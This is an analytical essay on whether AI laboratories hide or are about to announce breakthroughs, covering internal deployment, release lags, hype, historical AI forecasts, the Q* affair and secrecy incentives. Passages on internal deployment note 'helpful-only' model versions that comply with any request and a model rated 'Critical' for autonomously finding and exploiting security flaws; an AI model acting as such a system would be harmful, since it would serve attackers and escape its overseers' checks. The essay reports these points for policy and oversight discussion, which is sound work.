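# Secret and imminent breakthroughs in AI: whether to expect them, and how hype shapes what people believe about progress

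## What counts as a breakthrough, as secrecy and as hype

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, credits the results to an "internal frontier model". A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had not released the model. People who suspected AI laboratories of keeping their best systems to themselves now had an example from a laboratory itself.

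Some people who follow AI expect sudden, large advances that a laboratory is hiding or about to announce. Others expect steady progress and regard most talk of breakthroughs as hype. Who is right matters to investors, legislators and scientists because they have to plan around systems they cannot see. In guidelines that Constantin quotes, a group of mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the October release had already warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

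The word "breakthrough" is useful in this dispute only if some advances do not qualify. A workable definition is an advance well beyond what the recent trend led informed people to expect by that date. Under this definition, a proof of a famous, difficult theorem is not a breakthrough in AI if the trend already pointed to it for that year, while an unglamorous reduction in training costs might be. Incremental progress is improvement through many small steps that stays close to its earlier trend, and it can be fast. A capability that keeps doubling every few months is progressing incrementally, even if the newest model startles someone who last paid attention two years ago.

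### Four claims that people run together

Talk of secret or imminent breakthroughs usually mixes up four claims:

- Laboratories have better models than the public can use.
- A laboratory has a new method that nobody outside knows.
- A laboratory will soon announce a large advance.
- Progress as a whole will jump.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

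Few people dispute that AI laboratories have somewhat better models than the public. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. It is less clear how much better the private models are, and for how long. Good evidence would be work that outsiders can check and that no public model has managed. Proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, are a good example, although readers still have to take the company's word for which model wrote them. Readers also need to know how often the model failed. When OpenAI presented ten mathematical results by "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (1 August 2026) that it had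 not said how many problems were tried without success. A company cannot pick its successes so easily when outsiders set the questions, as they did in First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model on them in February.

Direct access is better still. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an independent evaluation group, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. OpenAI went further in November 2026, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would work on site. These assessors study safety, though, and nobody has asked them to judge whether a model is a breakthrough.

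A better model is poor evidence of a new method, because a laboratory can also get better results by using more computing power. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down and had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group involved about 10,000 AI agents running at once, and that the work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments in which the models write. An outsider cannot tell how much of the result came from an unknown technique and how much from a larger model or the volume of work. A large gain from the same amount of computing would be stronger evidence of a hidden method, as would a technique that other laboratories reproduce once they learn of it.

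Testimony is weaker evidence. After an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison said that people at a frontier laboratory usually know where capabilities stand months before anyone else. The researcher said this result was different because it used "recently developed techniques" and surprised many people inside the company. The usual head start comes from having better models, while surprise among colleagues suggests a new method, but the public had to take an employee's word for that surprise.

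A claim that an announcement is coming soon is easy to check if someone has named the thing and given a rough date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named Astra as an upcoming model on 18 August 2026, and three weeks later Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported its release. A reader in August therefore had good reason to expect a new model, but somewhat weaker reason to expect a large advance, since that prediction also depends on the size of the improvement. Rumours and hints from unnamed insiders are much weaker evidence, mostly because they seldom give a date or a size that could prove wrong.

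The claim that progress as a whole will jump needs the most support. One model's results in mathematics are not enough, because mathematics is unusual in having answers that a computer can check. The relevant evidence would be a change in the trend across many kinds of task and several companies, lasting beyond a single release. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement moved from a narrower claim to this broader one. A proof with a Lean formalisation gave the company excellent evidence that it had a better internal model. It then wrote that it believed AI had entered "the next period of AI progress" and offered the same results as further evidence. That may well be right, but a proof about fluids is only indirect evidence for it.

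### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The stages overlap in practice, and what is hidden from outsiders differs between them.

In training, a company adjusts a model's parameters on large amounts of data and tests unfinished versions along the way. It can keep both the training run and whatever is new about it secret. A model can produce something remarkable before its training is finished. OpenAI began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 28 August 2026. The model had produced the solution by 5 September, and OpenAI was still training it when the company announced the result three days later.

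Internal deployment begins when a company's staff start using a model in their work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that this is when outsiders know least about a model. Users, researchers, journalists and rivals can all examine a public model and report what it does, but information about a model in internal use comes out only when the company chooses to release it. The internal version may also be more capable than the public one, because companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems read private code or launch training runs. So even after a model goes on sale, the public may not know what the company can do with it.

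California and New York now require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential, so they narrow the gap only for regulators.

Safety testing happens at the same time. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Claude Mythos Preview model (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) before wide internal use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the company can't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in the "Critical" category. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model could, with the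 right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A delay of this kind can have a commercial reason as well as a safety one. The commercial reason, raised in AI Frontiers, is that releasing the model could give competitors tools to speed up their own research. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company is holding a model back for safety or for commercial advantage.

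Companies often release a model in two steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company released Astra, under the name GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access over the following days. General release lets anyone test what a model can do, but it does not disclose how the company made the model or what the company has built since. While the public was first seeing Astra, OpenAI was already training the Navier–Stokes model, which it called "significantly more capable".

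A model's release lag is the time between its first internal use and its general availability. For Astra it was more than a month, because an internal version was proving theorems by 1 August and general release came in September. That figure is a minimum, since the internal version must have existed for some time before OpenAI wrote up its results. Most estimates of release lag are also minimums, because companies have no need to publish the date on which staff first used a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report on this lack of information: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

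Unreleased models and internally deployed models are easy to confuse. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, reserve "internal deployment" for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that a company sells to the public and also uses for its own sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data. Their way of separating the two ideas is more useful. An unreleased model exists inside a company but is not available to the general public. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it.

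Unreleased models and internally deployed models overlap only partly. OpenAI's researchers have used Codex, the company's coding agent, to debug the training of later Codex versions, which is internal deployment of a product that customers also have. The Navier–Stokes model was unreleased, but in September OpenAI described an evaluation of it while it was still in training, which falls short of staff relying on it for daily work. Claude Mythos Preview was both unreleased and internally deployed for a time, because Anthropic's staff used it widely in the later stages of its development. Unreleased models are the relevant category for someone worried about hidden capabilities, while finding out whether AI is speeding up AI research means looking at internal deployment, including that of public models.

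### Hype, and claims that come true anyway

Hype consists of claims or expectations about a technology that exceed what the evidence at the time supports. An unsupported claim is therefore still hype if it turns out to be true, and a careful forecast does not become hype merely because it fails.

A rumour from the late summer of 2026 was hype, judging by the evidence that has since come out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had spent almost a year on the mathematics of fluids with heavy help from AI models. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their decisive advance to 15 August. Word of it grew as it spread, and on 1 September OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars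 each. The pair actually had a result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in the case where an outside force acts on it. The result is remarkable and closely related to the Navier–Stokes problem, but it is not one of the seven problems.

Four days later OpenAI's agents settled Navier–Stokes, one of the prize problems. The rumour and a leap in its own model's performance had prompted OpenAI to set the agents on every Millennium problem still open, and they took about 88 hours to settle this one. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that others have independently verified the proof. Within three months, two Millennium problems that were open on 1 September had been solved, as many as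 the rumour had claimed, and the rumour had helped to bring about the first solution. Even so, anyone who repeated the rumour on 1 September had no good reason to believe it.

Secrecy makes the test harder to apply because insiders and outsiders have different evidence. OpenAI's staff had watched their new model's scores climb, so their hope of solving a Millennium problem that week was less fanciful than a newspaper reader's would have been. An insider can reasonably expect something that would be hype if an outsider repeated it. Listeners can only weigh what the speaker discloses, so an insider who discloses nothing gives them little reason to believe the claim, even if it is right.

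### The two main positions

Some people believe that the most important advances will appear first inside a few laboratories, and that public models are a poor guide to what is coming. AI Frontiers expects that the gap between internal and public capabilities could widen and that some important systems may never be released to the public. The most ambitious version of this position adds what Williams calls the "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. AI systems would then help build more capable successors, which would help even more, in a process called recursive self-improvement. This would quickly produce systems far better than the most capable people at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems would transform the world very soon after they arrived. Many who believe in hidden models accept only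 part of this sequence.

People who hold the other position think that AI advances in steps close to an established trend, that a laboratory's private model is generally the next step, and that most announcements of a breakthrough go beyond the evidence. They disagree about how steep the trend is. Some dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete or predict that the approach is about to stall. Williams distinguishes this view from "responsible AI scepticism", which he leans towards and attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, among others. These sceptics accept that capabilities are growing fast and that machines could in principle match any human ability. They expect self-improvement to be slower than its proponents predict, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and everyday life to change more gradually.

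## Earlier promises and rumours, and what became of them

Sceptics often point out that AI researchers have promised machines with human abilities since the 1950s and have missed one deadline after another. This history is a good reason for doubt, but the famous failures differ a good deal. Some of the promised machines arrived decades late, and one of the most quoted promises was probably never made.

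### Herbert Simon's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a meeting of operations researchers four predictions about what would happen within ten years, in a talk he had prepared with Allen Newell. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had helped to write a program that found proofs in mathematical logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Critics would accept computer-written music as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

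None of this had clearly happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late and with vastly more computing power than Simon had. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Simon had admitted in the talk that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. One of his examples learned to tell two letters apart, and another played a fair game of checkers. He was extrapolating from early results, and further progress turned out to be much harder.

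Chess also mattered less than the pioneers thought, since Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else. The pioneers had expected a great chess program to capture the core of human thought, according to a history of the period quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Simon never conceded that he was wrong. In an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is defensible if the question is whether computers would ever do these things, but Simon had given a date of 1967, and anyone who planned around it would have been misled.

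Simon's other famous forecast, usually cited to a 1965 book, is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and thinks people exaggerate it, because Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving people face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines can do every job, so this softens only Simon's economic prediction. His technical prediction had plainly failed by 1980.

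### The perceptron

Claims about the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples, were grander and mostly had no date. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built it at Cornell with money from the US Navy. In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", as quoted in The Conversation's *We’ve been here before*. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes much the same claim to Rosenblatt himself, which suggests that journalists were not solely to blame.

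The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) described the engineering more soberly. Rosenblatt had simulated the perceptron on an IBM 704 computer, and a pilot machine was about a year from completion. Although nobody had yet built a system that could recognise its surroundings without human training, the Navy wrote that he had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept.

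The finished perceptron had 400 light sensors that acted as a retina, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A researcher would show it a slide and mark its answer right or wrong, and the machine would adjust the weight it gave to each incoming signal. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes a mid-1960s session in which it misclassified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair. Kilian Weinberger, a Cornell computer scientist, told the magazine that the perceptron mimicked a single neuron. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple networks of this kind could do, and funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing.

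Those who wrote off neural networks were wrong too, though they took much longer to find out. In the late 1980s, a team at Bell Labs under Yann LeCun trained networks to read handwritten ZIP codes. Faster chips and data from the internet later made neural networks the basis of modern AI. Rosenblatt's critics were right about his machine, but he had picked a good method, although an investor who believed him in 1958 would have waited about half a century for a return.

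### Lighthill and the first cuts

By the early 1970s, funders of AI research had noticed that its results fell short of what had been promised. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to assess the field. After two months' work, he concluded in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) that discoveries in AI had nowhere produced "the major impact that was then promised".

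Lighthill blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with every extra step. With 30 options at each step, there are 900 two-step sequences and about 590 trillion ten-step ones. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore be hopeless on a real one, and a computer ten times faster hardly helps. He found that programs did well only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular problem. Yet in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him that all-purpose machine intelligence on a human scale might arrive in the 1980s.

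John McCarthy, a founder of the field, observed in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. Some of Lighthill's own expectations also proved wrong. He thought machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but the Bell Labs team managed it some fifteen years later. He also saw little commercial future for machine translation. He had good evidence against the methods of his day, but he treated it as evidence that the tasks themselves were too hard.

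An overview published with the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Many accounts call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall sharply. The US government had already stopped paying for machine translation after a damning review in 1966. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA, the military agency behind the leading AI laboratories, from funding research without a direct military use.

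The historian Thomas Haigh thinks the first winter is largely a myth. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that the research council commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress was worried about military influence over universities. Meanwhile the field kept growing. Membership of SIGART, the main professional group for AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered, but his figures make it hard to believe that broken promises brought AI as a whole to a halt.

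### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The AI boom of the 1980s began with expert systems that worked. These programs apply rules that engineers have drawn from interviews with specialists, such as rules about which symptoms point to which infection. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes XCON, which at first used 480 rules to turn customers' orders into detailed specifications for computers made by DEC. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

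In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, including ones that people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the American government invested massively in the technology. He also co-founded three companies in the field. The warning worked, and in 1983 DARPA, as ARPA was now called, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. Britain set up its own programme. According to a textbook history quoted by Muehlhauser, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

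Japan ended the project in the early 1990s. It had produced parallel computers and logic-programming software that few manufacturers wanted, but not the intelligent machines. DARPA had abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought software to replace experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems. Few firms could afford that, and the market for the software collapsed. No one won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in AI between 1995 and 2010.

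In this case an AI winter did come, and some researchers had feared it. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that he called unlikely: the autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan's government would get out of computing, every start-up would go under, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI.

Hype was probably not the only cause. The computer scientist James Hendler argued that the American funding cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to have their effect (summarised in Wilson 2025, *NLP Meets the World*). Most of the promises in this boom were also fairly modest, although investors can still lose a lot of money by paying too much for a modest promise. Muehlhauser found that people were mainly selling profitable, specialised programs, and that few experts of the time spoke of human-level intelligence as a medium-term possibility.

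### The Q* story

Simon, Rosenblatt and Feigenbaum made their claims in public. In November 2023 the claim was about a secret.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November without a clear explanation. He returned within days, after staff threatened to leave. Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed sources, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Hetzner (2023) reports in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that the letter supposedly told directors that a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") had solved grade-school mathematics, which American children learn before high school. One of the sources said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had acknowledged the project and the letter in a memo to staff.

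People soon found other clues. The day before his dismissal, Altman had told a summit that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance". In September, an anonymous account called Jimmy Apples had posted that "AGI has been achieved internally". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* suggested that both remarks might refer to Q*. It also noted that Altman had said in early November that language models still needed another breakthrough to reach AGI, which suggests that OpenAI had not already achieved it.

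The letter is the least well-supported part of the story. Reuters had not seen it. A source told The Verge that the board never received it and that it played no role in the dismissal. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* also reported that the board had received no such letter about Q*. These denials were anonymous too, and they do not rule out that researchers wrote something that never reached the directors. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later attributed the decision to his lack of candour with the board.

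The mathematics sounded trivial. GPT-4, which the public could already use, answered about nine in ten questions on a standard test of grade-school word problems. If Q* mattered, it was because of how it reached its answers. The Decoder reported that the problems had not been in Q*'s training data. It also cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to give a language model more time and computing power to produce an answer.

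That detail turned out to be the most informative part of the affair. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. OpenAI released the result in September as o1. The company had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. o1 tended to do better the longer it worked on a problem, which gave laboratories a new way to improve answers by using more computing power.

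Three of the researchers described the work in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to improve models' mathematics. He became convinced when a newly trained model outscored every specialised system the team had built. When the model got stuck, it had also started to recognise its mistake and try another route. Brown said that years of research had gone into o1 and that a lot of it had not worked.

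The podcast does not establish how much of Q* ended up in o1. Q* comes up only when an interviewer jokes about code names. But the podcast does show how easily outsiders misread clues. When the name Strawberry leaked, people assumed it referred to the popular question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which chatbots got wrong. As far as Lightman knows, the name came from someone in the room who had been eating strawberries.

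Much of the rumour held up. OpenAI had an unreleased project called Q*, it involved mathematics, and the research behind it was important enough that other leading laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of o1. The claim that a letter about Q* helped lead to Altman's removal has not held up, and o1 was neither AGI nor a danger to humanity. It also wasn't sudden for the people who built it, even if it looked sudden from outside. Anyone who had read only the Reuters story had decent grounds for believing the project existed, weaker grounds for thinking it important and almost none for alarm.

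### How far a rumour should move belief

A calculation with invented figures illustrates the general problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a laboratory is hiding a breakthrough. A real breakthrough would produce a rumour 80% of the time, but a rumour would also arise 30% of the time if there were nothing to hide. In 1,000 such situations, 50 involve a breakthrough and 40 of those produce a rumour. The other 950 produce 285 rumours. Of the 325 rumours, 40 are true:

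0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.04 / 0.325 ≈ 12%

The rumour more than doubles the probability, but the breakthrough remains unlikely. The result depends mostly on the 30% rate of false rumours. If false rumours arose only 2% of the time and nothing else changed, the probability would be about 68%. A company that people gossip about constantly will have a high rate of false rumours, so a vague hint about it should change belief very little. A specific technical detail deserves more weight if people would rarely invent it. Ten articles that all rely on the same two sources deserve hardly more weight than one.

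### Overstatements in public

Companies also overstate results in official announcements. In November 2023 Google DeepMind said that its GNoME system had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures, which it equated to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. It described about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many closely resembled known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical.

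Open Forum's *AI ‘nothingburgers’* (2026) goes further and reports that experts dismissed the findings as hallucinations, which is also an overstatement. DeepMind had checked its candidates with physical calculations of their energy, and reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. The trouble was that DeepMind had presented a very long list of predicted structures, which are suggestions for chemists to try, as centuries of discovery.

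The overstatement before GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 was mostly in tone. Altman had said in an interview that the model made him feel useless, and on the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star from Star Wars. At the launch he likened GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Users found simple mistakes, mocked the misdrawn charts in OpenAI's presentation and protested at the removal of GPT-4o, which many preferred. Altman said a fault in the software that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer had made it seem much less capable than it was. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

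METR found that GPT-5 was roughly in line with the recent trend in its tests of longer tasks, although many commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling. GPT-5 was an incremental improvement, and it disappointed people because Altman had encouraged them to expect a leap. It was also a poor guide to OpenAI's unreleased models. A different, experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July, and Altman had said then that the public would not get that level of ability for many months.

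In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues online. Bloom objected that "open" in his catalogue means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. This was useful, because old results can be hard to find, but it was not what Weil had announced, and he deleted the post.

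Weil's claim was false when he made it, but it would have been reasonable as a forecast, because AI solved such a problem less than three months later. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 solved Erdős problem 728 with Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, judged that the AI had done so more or less autonomously. He also cautioned that many of the problems AI was solving were relatively easy and had received little attention. AI solved much harder problems later in the year.

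### The cases nobody remembers

Histories of failed promises leave out a lot, and some of what they include is doubtful. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. People still repeat the line as a classic example of AI hype. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and Muehlhauser lists reasons to distrust the article, whose author called Alan Turing "Ronald".

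People quote cautious forecasts less often than bold ones. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about three-quarters expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in a collection of 65 published ones came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people questioned by a single interviewer. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a sample.

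Rumours are even less well documented than forecasts. People remember Q* because something came of it, but they have forgotten most of the hints that led nowhere. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many real advances never leaked. Without those numbers we can't estimate how often a rumour is true, so the calculation above used invented ones. A regularly checked public record of predictions would at least help with forecasts. Most of the AI researchers who answered a survey for Rodney Brooks's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* favoured creating one, though the respondents were self-selected.

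The technology has also changed. Simon's programs and the expert systems of the 1980s followed hand-written rules, and they failed partly because people could not write enough rules. Today's models learn from data, so the old failures are weak evidence about the limits of the new method. They are better evidence of how researchers can misjudge the difficulty of their own work. Simon knew as much about AI as anyone alive in 1957, and Conversable Economist suggests that excitement may lead people with that much expertise to understate the difficulties.

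## Arguments for and against a sudden or hidden advance

Past broken promises about AI are a poor guide to whether a company could hide a large advance today. Rosenblatt and Feigenbaum wanted attention and public money, so they had little reason to conceal anything. Today's AI companies have reasons both to conceal their best models and to sell them.

### Reasons to keep a model private

A model that can do AI research is worth more to its owner if rivals can't use it. Stix and colleagues describe how this incentive for secrecy could strengthen itself. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a company whose model can do their work pulls ahead, which gives it more reason to keep the next model private.

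Companies already keep some things secret for this reason. In 2025, according to AI Frontiers, Google's engineers had a coding assistant that was trained on the company's own data and that nobody outside could use. More recently, the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

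Serving a model to customers also takes up scarce chips that could otherwise run experiments. A public model is easier to copy, because rivals can train a cheaper model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Finally, some models are dangerous if misused, which is the worry behind OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra.

### Reasons secrets get out

The main pressure against secrecy is financial. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and a company that sells nothing has to persuade investors to keep funding it. A company that holds back its best model also risks losing customers to a rival that releases its own.

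Employees take secrets with them when they change jobs, and California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, does not enforce most agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. Some employees leak or boast, and others want to publish because their reputations depend on it. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. Companies have since become much more guarded about what they publish.

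Theft is another risk. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. A foreign government that stole a model would probably tell no one, so an advance could spread beyond the company that made it and still be hidden from the public.

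For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether companies would release models that can meaningfully contribute to building frontier AI or keep them internal. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Separately, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use.

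Interviewees most often cited competitive advantage as a reason for secrecy (12 interviews), followed by limited computing power (ten). One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. As reasons against secrecy, interviewees cited financial pressure (ten) and government intervention (seven). A start-up founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy because laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year". One researcher who mentioned government intervention expected the FBI to raid a company that kept such a model to itself.

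These numbers are only a rough guide to informed opinion, because most of the 182 people the team invited declined and the team used Claude to classify the answers. The question is also dated. Under the study's broad definition, the public arguably has research-capable models already, since anyone can buy Codex, which OpenAI uses in its own research. So companies did release such models, but kept better ones for themselves for a time. One interviewee had predicted something close to this, with a company keeping its large original model and selling cheaper ones distilled from it.

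### How long GCHQ's secret lasted

Even if nobody leaks or steals a secret, a rival can discover the same thing independently. The best-known example comes from cryptography.

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Most cryptographers had assumed this was impossible. Ellis had no practical method, but Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973. In Cocks's method, the recipient multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and nobody knew a practical way to recover them from a large enough product. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listened.

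GCHQ kept all of this secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea, now called public-key cryptography, and essentially Williamson's method. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The agency therefore hid the fact that it was first for 27 years, but it had the knowledge to itself for much less time. Outsiders took about six years to reach Ellis's idea, under four to reach Cocks's method and about two to reach Williamson's. These shorter periods matter more to someone worried about a hidden breakthrough in AI.

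The sociologist Robert Merton thought that independent rediscovery was the normal pattern in science. In a 1961 paper, he described 264 cases that he and Elinor Barber had studied in which two or more people independently made the same discovery. Of these, 179 involved exactly two discoverers. Merton argued that discoveries depend on knowledge and problems that many researchers share, so once these are in place, several people are likely to make the same discovery.

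We can't use Merton's list to estimate what share of discoveries have more than one discoverer, because he and Barber collected only those that did. He argued that many apparently single discoveries would have been multiple if other researchers had not read about the first and stopped. That is hard to check, but it would mean that keeping a discovery secret leaves others working towards it. People at Stanford and MIT, for example, carried on because they didn't know that GCHQ had already made the same discoveries.

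In some ways an AI company would find it harder than GCHQ did to stay ahead. Few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas thousands of people at several AI companies now work on similar problems. GCHQ's staff also risked prosecution if they talked. A hint that something is possible can be enough to make a rival try it, as when a rumour prompted OpenAI to work on the Millennium problems.

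The comparison is too reassuring in other ways. Computers of the 1970s were too slow to make much use of Cocks's method, and GCHQ gained little from its lead. An AI company can put a better model to work the same day, possibly to help build the next one, so even a lead of a few months could matter. Rivals would also need enormous data centres to train a frontier model, whereas Cocks needed only pen and paper. That requirement slows down most potential rivals, but it also makes a large secret project harder to hide.

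The GCHQ example is also a single case, and people know about it because the agency eventually chose to disclose it. A secret that nobody rediscovered or disclosed would not appear in any history.

### How progress could jump

A company could keep a model secret for a year and still be only a year ahead on the usual trend. It would need a sudden jump in progress to be far ahead.

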